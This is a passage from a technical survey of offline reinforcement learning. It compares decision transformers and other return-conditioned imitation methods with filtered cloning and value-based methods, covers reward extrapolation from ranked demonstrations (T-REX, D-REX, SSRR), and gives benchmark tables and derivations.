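| Pong | 85.2 | 72.7 | 111.9 | 106.1 |
| Seaquest | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The decision transformer did better than the filtered clone in three of the four games, probably because the filter left too little data. In Pong, a clone trained on the top tenth of the data scored only 2.5. The Breakout result is uncertain, since the scores from the three training runs had a standard deviation of 97.5.

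Access to earlier steps also mattered. When the model was given only the current step, its score fell from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong and from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout. Chen and colleagues suggest that earlier steps help the model identify which of the recorded policies it is following.

They also tested the model on D4RL, a standard collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning. The next table shows scores averaged over its three walking and running tasks, where 100 is the score of an expert program. The last column comes from Emmons and colleagues, who re-ran CQL on a corrected version of the recordings.

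| Recordings | Plain clone | Decision transformer | CQL, as first compared | CQL, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mediocre program | 61.4 | 61.4 | 60.5 | 65.5 |
| A program's attempts while it was learning | 22.9 | 62.0 | 40.5 | 77.1 |
| One mediocre and one expert program | 58.7 | 100.8 | 90.7 | 99.1 |

Asking for a high return did no better than plain cloning when one mediocre program made all the recordings, which agrees with Kumar and colleagues' result. It helped a great deal when the recordings varied in quality. The decision transformer appeared to beat CQL by nearly 11 points on average, but it trailed by about 6 when CQL used the corrected recordings.

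With this much data, filtering worked as well as return conditioning. On the first two kinds of recordings in the table, a clone trained on the top tenth averaged 61.6 and the decision transformer averaged 61.7. Chen and colleagues object that finding the best fraction to keep requires testing the clone in the environment, but in practice the decision transformer needs similar tests to find a good target return.

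Return conditioning had a clearer advantage over CQL when the recordings gave the whole reward at the end of each episode. On three sets of recordings of a hopping robot, CQL scored between 2 and 9, while the decision transformer scored between 60.7 and 107.3, close to its results when the recordings gave a reward at every step.

### What RvS found essential

Emmons and colleagues tested how much of this success depended on the transformer by using an ordinary two-layer network that saw only the current situation and the request. On the same walking and running tasks, it averaged 71.7, compared with 74.7 for the decision transformer and 74.0 for a carefully tuned filtered clone.

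The size of the network mattered more than its design. The network worked best with wider layers than usual, perhaps because it has to represent poor policies as well as good ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorizing, helped on one kitchen task but hurt on a maze task. Prediction error on held-out actions was a poor guide to these choices, since some kitchen policies with nearly the same error differed in return by a factor of up to 1.4.

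What the user asks for can matter even more. In mazes, a model given the desired return scored 25.6, while one given the location of the goal scored 53.5. In the kitchen, a model given the desired return scored 1.0 and one given a description of the finished kitchen scored 54.0, though a plain clone already scored 51.5. Specifying a goal requires knowing what the reward is for, so the models given goals had more information than the recorded rewards provide.

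Emmons and colleagues also found that the model doesn't always achieve the score the user requests. One set of walking recordings came from a mediocre program and an expert one. A request for 100 produced a score of about 70, and a request for 110 produced about 105. The model could imitate either program but could not perform at a level between them. The researchers therefore tuned the requested score for each task, using values from 40 to 110, and did not settle how to choose it from recordings alone.

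### Letting the model choose its target

A fixed target is even less practical for a model that plays many games, because a good score in one game may be impossible in another. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) trained a single network with 200 million parameters on recordings of 41 Atari games. The recordings covered 4.1 billion steps by DQN programs, from their first attempts to their best play.

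This model sees the screen first, then predicts the return, and only then predicts the action. It therefore learns which returns are plausible in each situation. When it plays, it draws a target return with a probability proportional to

$$P(g|s)\,\exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{g-g_{\text{low}}}{g_{\text{high}}-g_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

and then draws an action for that target. Lee and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 10 and used returns from −20 to 100. A return of 100 thus gets a weight $e^5 \approx 148$ times that of a return of 40, so the model favors it unless it is more than 148 times as rare. The model draws a new target at every step.

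Combining this rule with the Bayes formula shows how it relates to the weighted cloning in the previous section. Write $w(g)$ for the exponential factor. Averaged over the possible targets, the chance of an action is proportional to

$$\beta(a|s)\;\mathbb{E}\left[w(g)\,|\,s,a\right]$$

In the ideal case, the model behaves like a clone trained with exponential weights on returns, and a developer can change $\kappa$ without retraining. This weighting averages the exponentials of an action's returns, so it favors actions that occasionally lead to a very high return, even though that return may be luck. Advantage weighting instead takes the exponential of an action's average result.

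Lee and colleagues report that the model scored 126% of human level, averaged over the middle half of the games, compared with 101% for the recordings. In 31 of the 41 games, it also beat a clone that didn't use returns. Since the recordings include the play of beginners, beating the best recorded score is a stricter test. The model's three best episodes beat that score by a wide margin in some games, though picking the best episodes favors lucky ones. Programs trained on a single game still did better overall than the multi-game model.

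Bad episodes also helped in this experiment. A smaller version of the model did better when trained on all the recordings than when trained on only the best tenth, and it also beat a clone of that best tenth.

### Comparisons since 2025

Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the decision transformer with filtered cloning on tasks that give a reward only at the end. On nine sets of walking and running data, a clone of the top tenth of episodes had an average score of 78.2, compared with 75.4 for the decision transformer, and scored higher on seven of the nine. On two robot-arm tasks, a clone of the successful episodes succeeded 89% of the time and the decision transformer 86%. The clone also trained in about a third of the time.

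These small differences fit the argument that the two methods have nearly the same target policy when the reward only separates good episodes from bad ones. On the walking and running tasks, Omori and colleagues also trained a decision transformer on just the top tenth, and its average fell to 72.9. The transformer therefore seems to learn something from the poor episodes, but not enough to beat the simpler method.

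Caunhye and Jeewa (2025), in *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested the decision transformer on Ant, the four-legged walker, against CQL and implicit Q-learning, the method that estimates values with a lopsided squared error. In one test they replaced the rewards with a single label, 1 for the top quarter of episodes and 0 for the rest. The scores below are for a mixture of mediocre and expert recordings:

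| Reward in the recordings | Decision transformer | CQL | Implicit Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per episode | 120.6 | 103.4 | 86.0 |
| A reward at every step | 90.2 | 107.0 | 124.2 |

The decision transformer did worse with more detailed rewards, probably because someone then has to choose a good target. With the labels, asking for a 1 means asking it to imitate the top quarter. Caunhye and Jeewa didn't test a filtered clone, which might have done equally well with the labels. The decision transformer was also the slowest to train, at 7.5 hours, compared with 5 for CQL and 2 for implicit Q-learning.

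They interpret scores above 100 as improvements on the expert demonstrations, but this is uncertain because all three methods also scored about 120 when they learned from expert recordings alone. There is no plain clone for comparison, so we can't rule out that the recorded expert itself scored that high.

The older benchmark scores are little help in judging which method is best now. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) reports that recent methods have largely saturated D4RL when they can use all of its data. The paper therefore tests methods with only 10,000 recorded steps per task, and on a newer benchmark.

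Researchers continue to modify the decision transformer. *Decision Titan* (2026) gives it a long-term memory. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) adds a learned estimate of action values, which makes the decision transformer more like the methods it was meant to replace. It also changes how the network processes its inputs, because earlier work had found that standard transformers make too little use of the requested return. Srivastava's and Kumar's teams had found the same problem in simpler networks in 2019.

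*Tiny Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion using Decision Transformers* (2024) applies return-conditioned imitation to controlling a walking robot, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (2025) applies it to managing how phones move between the cells of a mobile network. In both fields, letting an untrained program experiment on the real system could be expensive, so learning from existing recordings is attractive.

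## Where return conditioning fails

Asking for a high score works well if high scores in the data come from good decisions and the data includes a score close to the one requested. It can fail if the recorded scores came from luck, if the best behavior combines parts of different episodes, or if the requested score is higher than any in the data.

### Mistaking luck for skill

Suppose a demonstrator chooses equally often between a safe action that always pays 0.9 and a gamble that pays 1 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The demonstrator averages 0.5. Only the gamble ever pays 1, so by the Bayes formula in the previous section, a request for 1 gives

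$$P(\text{gamble}|1) = 0.5 \times \frac{0.1}{0.05} = 1$$

The imitator gambles every time and averages 0.1. More data wouldn't help, because this is already the exact solution.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use this example and note that requesting 0.9 instead would solve it. They also describe a case in which no request works. One action gives a return of 1 with 90% probability, but the demonstrators choose it only 10% of the time. The other gives a return of 1 with 10% probability, and they choose it 90% of the time. Each action accounts for half of the recorded 1s, so an imitator asked for 1 picks them equally often. Its return averages 0.5, although always choosing the first action would average 0.9. The only other return in the data is 0, and requesting that is much worse.

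This imitator still beats its demonstrators, who average 0.18, whereas the imitator that always gambles does worse than its demonstrator. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* helps explain the difference. If the only possible returns are success and failure, exact conditioning on success can't lower the success rate. For a single decision, the relative gain is

$$\frac{V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}}}{V_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{V_{\text{old}}^2}$$

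where $Q$ is an action's success rate, $V$ is a policy's overall success rate, and the variance is over the demonstrators' choices. Here the right side is 0.0576/0.0324 ≈ 1.78, which is the relative rise from 0.18 to 0.5. In the gamble, a request for 1 in effect counts 0.9 as a failure. The request doubles the chance of earning 1, from 5% to 10%, but lowers the average return. The paper warns that any cutoff on returns can pull the policy away from the real objective in this way.

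### A guarantee for nearly deterministic tasks

Theorem 1 of Brandfonbrener and colleagues limits how far the imitator can fall short of a request $f$. It applies to tasks with $H$ steps, each of which pays between 0 and 1, and makes three assumptions:

- From every starting situation, at least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded episodes have exactly the requested return.
- Each action has a usual reward and a usual next situation, and the chance of anything else happening is at most $\varepsilon$.
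- After each step, the remaining request falls by the reward received.

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the average return $J$ then satisfies

$$f - J \le \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

If the request varies with the starting situation, $f$ is its average. In a fully deterministic task, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the imitator gets at least what the user requests. The factor $H^2$ arises because a surprise can happen at any of $H$ steps and reduce the return by up to $H$ points. The factor $1/\alpha$ arises because, if few episodes have the requested return, even a small amount of luck could explain most of them.

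For example, suppose a task has 10 steps and the chance of a surprise is one in 10,000. If a tenth of the episodes have the requested return, the imitator falls short by at most 0.12 points. If only one in a thousand do, the bound is just over 10 points, which guarantees nothing because the maximum score is 10. For the gamble, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, so the bound is 2.2, while the actual shortfall is 0.9.

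### Conditioning on what the imitator controls

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) points out that the usual benchmarks hide this problem because they are deterministic or nearly so. The paper proves that, with unlimited data, an imitator reliably achieves a goal only if knowing that an episode reached the goal reveals nothing extra about how the environment responded to the actions. A return of 1 from the gamble doesn't meet this condition because it reveals that the gamble succeeded.

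ESPER addresses this failure by sorting episodes into groups and replacing each episode's return with its group's average. If the safe episodes form one group and the gambles another, their labels are 0.9 and 0.1, and asking for 0.9 selects the safe action. The hard part is grouping episodes by behavior rather than luck. ESPER trains one network to predict the next situation from the history, the latest action and the group. A second network is trained to assign groups that help predict the demonstrator's actions but not the next situation. A group of lucky gambles would help predict the next situation, so training discourages it.

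Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on a gambling task, on Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and on a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048. The best possible average score in each is 1.

| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

For Connect Four, the paper's text gives the decision transformer a best score of only 0.2, which contradicts the paper's table. In the game 2048, the decision transformer did no better with all five million recorded steps than with 5% of them. CQL, which estimates the average value of each action, solves the gambling task without any fix. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise describes the weakness as fundamental and not shared by value-based methods.

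ESPER has to predict what the environment will do, so it may fail where that is hard. Its results also depend on the training settings and on which of many possible groupings it finds. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) adds that ESPER doesn't account for randomness in the rewards themselves, and that if two groups with quite different behavior have the same average return, a request for that return mixes them.

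Their own method replaces the return with a learned label $z$ for each episode. If $h_t$ is everything up to the current situation, the label has to satisfy

$$I(r_t; z \,|\, h_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad I(s_{t+1}; z \,|\, h_t, a_t) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The label can therefore describe what the demonstrator went on to do, but not how lucky the demonstrator was. Before acting, the program samples many labels, estimates the average return for each and uses the best. If the constraints hold and the fit is perfect, the policy's true average return equals the estimate.

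In the two-action example where no request works, this method came close to the best possible score after training on 1,000 recordings, while return conditioning and filtered cloning still favored neither action. Yang and colleagues also tested their method on FrozenLake, a game in which the player often slips sideways on ice. When 30% of the demonstrator's actions were random, their method and the decision transformer did about equally well. At 70%, the decision transformer was hardly better than a plain clone, but their method still learned a reasonable policy.

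### Joining the good halves of two episodes

Removing luck doesn't help an imitator combine episodes, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two drivers, Ana and Ben, start on the same square and pass through the same doorway after the same number of moves. They collect different rewards on the way:

| Route | Before the doorway | After the doorway | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 1 | 7 |
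| Ben | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Ana's first half, then Ben's second | 6 | 8 | 14 |

As in the earlier example of stitching, dynamic programming finds the third route by working backward from the end. In a deterministic task, it gives each situation the value

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[r(s,a) + V(s')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and the maximum is over the recorded actions. The doorway is worth 8, so starting like Ana is worth 14 and starting like Ben is worth 10.

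A return-conditioned imitator with a target return of 10 copies Ben from start to finish, since only his episode has that return. No episode has a return of 14, so for that target the Bayes formula divides zero by zero and the network has to extrapolate. If it happened to follow Ana's first half, the remaining target at the doorway would be 8, and it would correctly continue like Ben. But Ana's first moves appear in the training data only with a return of 7, so the data doesn't link them to a high target.

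Reading earlier steps can make this worse. A decision transformer that remembers Ana's first half has only ever seen Ana's second half follow it.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated point that had to move around a wall to a goal. Some recordings went from the start toward the top without reaching the goal, and others reached the goal from the left side. The simple return-conditioned network of Emmons and colleagues, which uses only the current situation, did almost as well as dynamic programming. The decision transformer failed completely because it kept imitating the recordings that went from the start toward the top.

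The simple network had apparently succeeded by following the demonstrators' usual behavior until it reached a place where the request was informative. When the researchers added recordings that went from the start to the right, it failed too. One of the two dynamic programming methods also struggled with the added recordings, so a method that can stitch in theory doesn't always do so in practice.

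### Why the data can grow exponentially

Even if the best episode is possible, it may be too rare to expect in the data. In another deterministic example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the demonstrators choose equally often between two branches. Each correct step earns 1 point in the better branch and half a point in the worse one, but the demonstrators take the correct step only 10% of the time in the better branch, compared with 50% in the worse one. A wrong step ends the scoring in either branch.

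Earning three points takes three correct steps in the better branch, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001, and six in the worse branch, which has probability 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016. A request for 3 points therefore makes the imitator about 16 times as likely to choose the worse branch, and larger requests, up to $H/2$, strengthen this preference. Only a request above $H/2$, which the worse branch can't reach, selects the better one. Such returns occur in at most one episode in $10^{H/2}$, or one in ten billion if episodes last 20 steps.

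Return conditioning needs a sufficiently good complete episode in its training data, unless the network generalizes well from worse ones. Dynamic programming can assemble a perfect episode from correct steps in different episodes, so it needs only enough recordings of each kind of step.

Return-conditioned methods failed in a similar way on data from a point that moved mostly at random. The point earned 1 for each step in a goal region and lost 1 for each step in a larger ring around it. A random walk that reaches the goal usually spends more time in the ring, so good behavior near the goal tends to appear in episodes with poor returns. The methods never learned to earn a positive return. They did well when the reward instead rose gradually toward the goal, though not as well as implicit Q-learning.

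### Repairs that look ahead

Changing the requested return during an episode can help return conditioning stitch. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called R²CSL. At each step, the request is set to the highest return that any recorded episode achieved from the current situation onward, instead of being counted down from the original request. In large tasks, a second network estimates a return near the top of the recorded range.

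If the imitator starts somewhere that only Ana started, R²CSL first conditions on a return of 7 and follows Ana to the doorway, then conditions on 8 and follows Ben. But if Ana and Ben share a starting square, it first conditions on 10 and follows Ben all the way, even though Ana's first half was better.

To fix this, Liu and colleagues go backward through the episodes and raise the recorded returns:

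$$\tilde g_h = r_h + \max\{f^*(s_{h+1}),\; \tilde g_{h+1}\}$$

Here $f^*$ is the best return from the next situation according to the previous pass, and $\tilde g_{h+1}$ is the updated return of the rest of the episode. After one pass, Ana's episode has a return of 6 + 8 = 14. The imitator now follows Ana when conditioned on a return of 14, then follows Ben when conditioned on a return of 8.

Liu and colleagues prove that, in deterministic tasks, $H-1$ passes are enough to find the best policy that uses only recorded actions. Even without these passes, the method is at least as good as ordinary return conditioning with any requested return from the data. The guarantee for full stitching comes from passing returns backward, which is very close to dynamic programming, although Liu and colleagues stress that each pass uses only returns from the previous one.

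The benchmark tests used the version without relabeling. The table compares it with ordinary return conditioning and two methods that also learn action values. The maze column gives success rates in a medium-sized maze.

| Method | Walking and running | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, best of three fixed requests | 58.2 | 0.2% |
| Simple network with R²CSL | 66.9 | 0.5% |
| Decision transformer | 74.7 | 0% |
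| Decision transformer with R²CSL | 76.4 | 3.4% |
| R²CSL with learned action values | 85.0 | 48.4% |
| QT, an earlier transformer with learned action values | 89.8 | 59.3% |

Better requests helped the simple network on walking and running tasks, where a user would otherwise have to find a good request by trial and error. They made almost no difference in the maze, where only learned action values brought a large improvement.

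Return conditioning can also fail when the target return is set too low. In a small navigation task where 10% of the recordings reached the goal, aiming for the 95th percentile of returns worked, but aiming for the 85th failed. When only 1% reached the goal, the target had to be the 99th percentile.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that R²CSL doesn't solve the problem of luck. The highest recorded return in the gamble is 1, so R²CSL would gamble every time.

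### Asking for more than anyone scored

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that performance usually follows the requested return up to about the highest return in the data, but may drop sharply beyond it. Requesting an expert's score can therefore backfire in the many datasets where the best recorded return is well below what an expert could achieve.

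On a walking task, the simple network's performance held up when the recordings contained many good episodes but collapsed when most had low returns. The decision transformer's performance stayed fairly level in both cases. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that this was because the transformer receives the request as a separate entry in its sequence and can learn to ignore it. When they tested this by merging the request and the situation into one entry, the transformer's performance collapsed too. The transformer's reliability therefore seems to come from ignoring extreme requests.

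Their remedy has two parts. Training draws episodes with high returns more often, without discarding the rest. For the simple network, it also takes episodes from the top 5%, raises their recorded returns by a random amount $\epsilon$ to at least the highest return in the data, and still trains the policy to output the recorded actions. The added loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert a_t - \pi(s_t, g_t + \epsilon)\rVert^2\right]$$

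where $g_t$ is the return that followed. (The network actually uses this return divided by the number of remaining steps.) The policy thus learns to respond to an impossible request by acting like the best demonstrators.

The next table shows the effect when the user requests an expert's return. As before, 0 matches random behavior and 100 matches an expert.

| Recordings | Simple network | With remedy | Decision transformer | With remedy |
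|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, a program's attempts while learning | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 | 60.5 |
| HalfCheetah, one mediocre program | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| HalfCheetah, a program's attempts while learning | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Average over nine datasets | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 | 71.9 |

The average improved by 18% for the simple network and 8% for the transformer. Capping requests at the highest recorded return would be simpler, but the best request differed between datasets, and on one it was only 80% of that maximum.

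Sampling good episodes more often also raised the simple network's success rate from 1% to 24% in the same kind of medium maze that Liu and colleagues used. The failure in that maze is therefore partly due to how rare successful episodes are, and not only to the lack of stitching.

Even requests within the recorded range can produce the wrong result. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) examined decision transformers that take a requested total safety cost for the episode as well as a requested return. On some tasks the policies exceeded the requested cost, on some they were far more cautious than necessary, and on others they did both, depending on the request.

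Wachi and colleagues extend the guarantee for nearly deterministic tasks to rewards that can vary slightly, such as continuous measurements. Under their assumptions, the gap between requested and actual returns consists mainly of a small bias and an error that shrinks as the number of recorded episodes grows. This error changes smoothly with the request, so trying a few requests helps predict the results of nearby ones. Their method uses such trials to search for a better request while keeping the safety cost below its limit with high probability. The search requires new trials in the real environment but no retraining of the policy.

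### When the result can exceed the best demonstration

In a deterministic task, an imitator asked for a return that appears in the data can achieve it every time, but it then only matches an episode already recorded. It can still beat every demonstrator's average, as the imitator in the previous section did when it scored 14 on request after learning from a driver who averaged 10.

To exceed the best recorded episode, the network has to extrapolate correctly to higher requests. This is plausible when better episodes differ from worse ones in a regular way, such as when a higher score just takes more correct turns of the same kind. Nguyen and colleagues requested five times the recorded maximum in two Atari games, Q\*bert and Seaquest, and report returns far above the best recorded one. But on the scale where 100 matches a professional player, their method scored 19.1 in Q\*bert and 1.4 in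 Seaquest, while Chen and colleagues' plain clone, which received no request, scored 17.3 and 2.1. The high request may therefore have contributed little.

Learned values are more dependable than return conditioning for outperforming the best demonstration, because the learner can use them to identify parts of different episodes that fit together. This requires accurate values and data that contains all the parts.

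When outcomes depend partly on luck, the best demonstration's return may be impossible to match on average. In one gambling task, the best recorded return is 1, but no policy can average more than 0.9.

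## Inferring the goal from ranked demonstrations

Reward extrapolation learns a reward function from ranked demonstrations, then searches by trial and error for actions that earn more reward than the best demonstration. A return-conditioned imitator given a record score as its target instead has to predict which actions would produce it. Reward extrapolation requires a ranking and, unlike methods that use only recordings, new trials in the environment.

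### What a ranking adds

Suppose three recordings show a robot running 1, 2 and 3 meters before it falls. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is designed to find a reward that makes the recorded behavior look nearly optimal, so it might produce a reward for covering about 2 meters. A robot that optimizes this reward will stop at about 2 meters. A reward of zero for everything also fits the recordings, because every behavior is then optimal.

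Now suppose someone ranks the runs from longest to shortest. A reward of one point per meter explains this ranking, but neither of the previous two rewards does. A robot that optimizes the per-meter reward will run as far as it can.

The ranking doesn't prove that farther is always better, though. Another reward might give a point for each of the first three meters and subtract a point for every meter after that. It gives the recorded runs the same totals, 1, 2 and 3, so the learner can't use the data to distinguish it from the first reward. Reward extrapolation succeeds only if the learner extends the trend beyond the demonstrations and the true reward also follows that trend.

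A ranking is more informative than a single good example. If an expert always takes action a, the learner knows that a is best, but not whether another action b would be a small mistake or a disaster. This matters if a stops working. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning*, Brown and colleagues prove that knowing a complete ranking of policies leaves no more possible reward functions than knowing only the best policy.

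They also estimate how quickly comparisons narrow down the candidates. If each comparison rules out half of the remaining wrong rewards, then ruling out $x$ percent of them takes

$$k = \log_2\frac{1}{1-x/100}$$

comparisons, so seven are enough for 99%. This assumes comparisons drawn at random from all possible ones. Real demonstrations are less informative, and no number of comparisons between runs of 1 to 3 meters would reveal the value of the fourth meter.

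### From a ranking to a policy

T-REX, the method in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations*, trains a neural network to give each situation a reward. Adding up these rewards over run $i$ gives its predicted return, $\hat R_i$. The predicted probability that run $j$ is better than run $i$ is

$$P(j \succ i) = \frac{e^{\hat R_j}}{e^{\hat R_i} + e^{\hat R_j}}$$

For every pair in which $j$ ranks higher, training minimizes $-\log P(j \succ i)$. If the network gives one point per meter, the 3-meter run has a 73% probability of beating the 2-meter run. At three points per meter, the probability is 95%. Training therefore pushes the predicted returns apart in the right order. The method doesn't use the demonstrators' actions, so video is enough.

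Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, very few for a network that learns from images. Brown and colleagues therefore compared short clips, 50 to 100 observations long in most of their Atari games, and labeled the clip from the better run as better. Some of these labels are wrong because a bad run can contain good moments, but with 6,000 pairs the network can still learn what is more common in good runs. In these games, the clip from the better run also never started earlier than the other clip, which biased the network toward giving higher rewards as the game progressed.

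An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then played 50 million frames of each game to maximize the learned reward, without access to the score. The researchers also hid the on-screen score and number of lives from the reward network so it couldn't base the reward on them.

The demonstrations came from a program at 12 stages of its training. The table compares the best of them with T-REX, using two different sources for the ranking:

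| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by score | T-REX, ranked by crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 3,457.2 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 253.2 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −13.0 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 655.3 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,005.3 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games when the demonstrations were ranked by their true scores. These rankings contained no mistakes, which a user couldn't normally count on. The figures are also for the best of three training runs, which someone without access to the true scores couldn't identify.

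The crowd rankings are a more realistic test. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched pairs of videos and chose the better performance, with six votes per pair. The most common answer was right for 59% to 88% of the pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX beat the best demonstration in five games. Enduro had the least accurate ranking, and T-REX scored almost nothing there. But accuracy doesn't fully explain the results, since only 63% of the answers were right in Beam Rider and T-REX still did slightly better than with the true ranking.

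In a separate test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, T-REX tolerated having about 15% of pairs ranked in the wrong order. Brown and colleagues created these errors by swapping neighbors in the ranking, so most of the misordered pairs were runs of similar quality.

They also tried T-REX on demonstrations by human novices in five games, again ranked by score. It beat the best person's run in three:

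- Q\*bert, by 6,869 to 875
- Space Invaders, by 1,092 to 470
- Video Pinball, by 20,000 to 4,210

T-REX scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge and less than half the best human score in Ms Pacman. Both games, like Hero, involve navigating a maze while balancing several objectives.

One test of T-REX used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. In the best demonstration from the poorest set, the robot crawled 12.5 units. With T-REX it crawled 46.9 units, while a program trained on the true reward covered 199. T-REX had apparently learned that faster is better, but not that another gait would be faster still.

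If the demonstrations come from a learner that is improving, they can be ranked automatically by assuming that later ones are better. When Brown and colleagues did this, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in every HalfCheetah and Hopper test. But on Ant, the four-legged walker, it covered only 1.3 units with the better of two sets of demonstrations, while the best demonstration covered 54.6. Using the true ranking increased T-REX's distance only to 7.3.

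### Making a ranking by adding noise

D-REX creates its own ranking from unranked demonstrations. It first clones the demonstrator, then makes the clone act at random some of the time. The clone should do worse as it takes more random actions, so D-REX ranks its runs from least to most random. It then learns a reward from the ranked runs using T-REX's procedure. In the Atari games, Brown and colleagues recorded 20 runs at each of five noise levels, from 2% to 100% random actions.

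Suppose the clone picks the right action with probability $\beta$, and a random action is almost always wrong. With a share $\eta$ of random actions, the share of wrong actions is

$$1 - \beta(1-\eta)$$

If $\beta$ is 0.6, the clone is wrong 40% of the time without noise, 70% of the time when half its actions are random, and nearly always when all of them are random. The robot might run 3 meters without noise, 2 meters with some noise and 1 meter with a lot. This gives the same ranking as before.

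The method assumes that moving further from random behavior, in the same direction as the demonstrator, will produce even better behavior. This is plausible if the demonstrator's remaining errors look like noise, but noise also disrupts habits. If a driver always makes the same detour, the noisier, lower-ranked runs will contain less of it, so the learned reward may favor the detour.

The theory behind D-REX gives a condition under which a learner is sure to beat the average demonstration. It treats the learned reward as a weighted sum of features of the situation, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. The condition is

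$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is how far the demonstrations' average return falls short of the best possible return. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the best policy and the learned one in any feature's expected discounted total. The term $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward for any situation, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, here below 1.

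The right side limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. Errors in the learned reward can add up to at most $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ over a discounted run. The factor of 2 is needed because these errors can raise the learned policy's estimated return while lowering the best policy's. If the demonstrations fall short of the best policy by more than this limit, the learned policy must beat their average.

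For example, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can earn more than 100 points. If the learned reward is never off by more than 0.01, the last term is 2 points, and a poor demonstrator can easily fall short of the best policy by more than that. If the learned reward is off by 0.5 somewhere, the term is 100 points, which no shortfall can exceed, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

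The condition is hard to use in practice. The largest error may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, where the learner has to extrapolate. A small $\epsilon_\Phi$ also means the learned policy already behaves much like the best one, so the theorem assumes much of what a user wants to know.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, by 77% on Hopper and 418% on HalfCheetah. These results are again from the best of three training runs. The Hopper scores varied widely, averaging 2,072 with a standard deviation of 1,574. GAIL, which trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish its behavior from the demonstrations, scored 2,700 on Hopper, also far above the best demonstration's 1,168. The Hopper result is therefore weak evidence that inferring a goal was necessary.

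Brown and colleagues tested a simpler explanation for the Atari results. Before using the learned rewards, they converted them to numbers between 0 and 1, so every extra moment of play earned something. Perhaps the programs learned only to stay alive. To check, the researchers trained programs that got one point per step of survival and nothing else:

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward for survival only |
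|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,583.5 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.8 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624 |

D-REX did better than the survival reward in every game but Pong, so it learned something about the goal. But the survival reward alone beat the best demonstration in three games. In those games, much of the improvement over the demonstrations could come from 50 million frames of practice at staying alive.

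In early versions of D-REX, the program sometimes sat at the start screen and collected small rewards indefinitely. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding four recordings of doing nothing and ranking them last. They acknowledge that this builds in some knowledge of the task.

### Using the amount of noise

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, show why this loses information. Take three runs with increasing noise and hold the predicted returns of the first and last fixed at $r_1$ and $r_3$. The middle return affects the loss only through the gaps $r_1 - r_2$ and $r_2 - r_3$, and the loss treats both gaps alike. The loss is therefore lowest at

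$$r_2 = \frac{r_1 + r_3}{2}$$

If the clean run gets 100 points and the fully random run gets 0, the middle run gets 50, whether it had 1% noise or 50%. But a run with 1% noise may actually perform almost as well as the clean one.

Their method, SSRR, estimates how quickly performance falls. It starts with an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning method, which infers a rough reward and a policy from the demonstrations. It adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward, and fits an S-shaped curve to the scores:

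$$\sigma(\eta) = \frac{c}{1+e^{-k(\eta - x_0)}} + y_0$$

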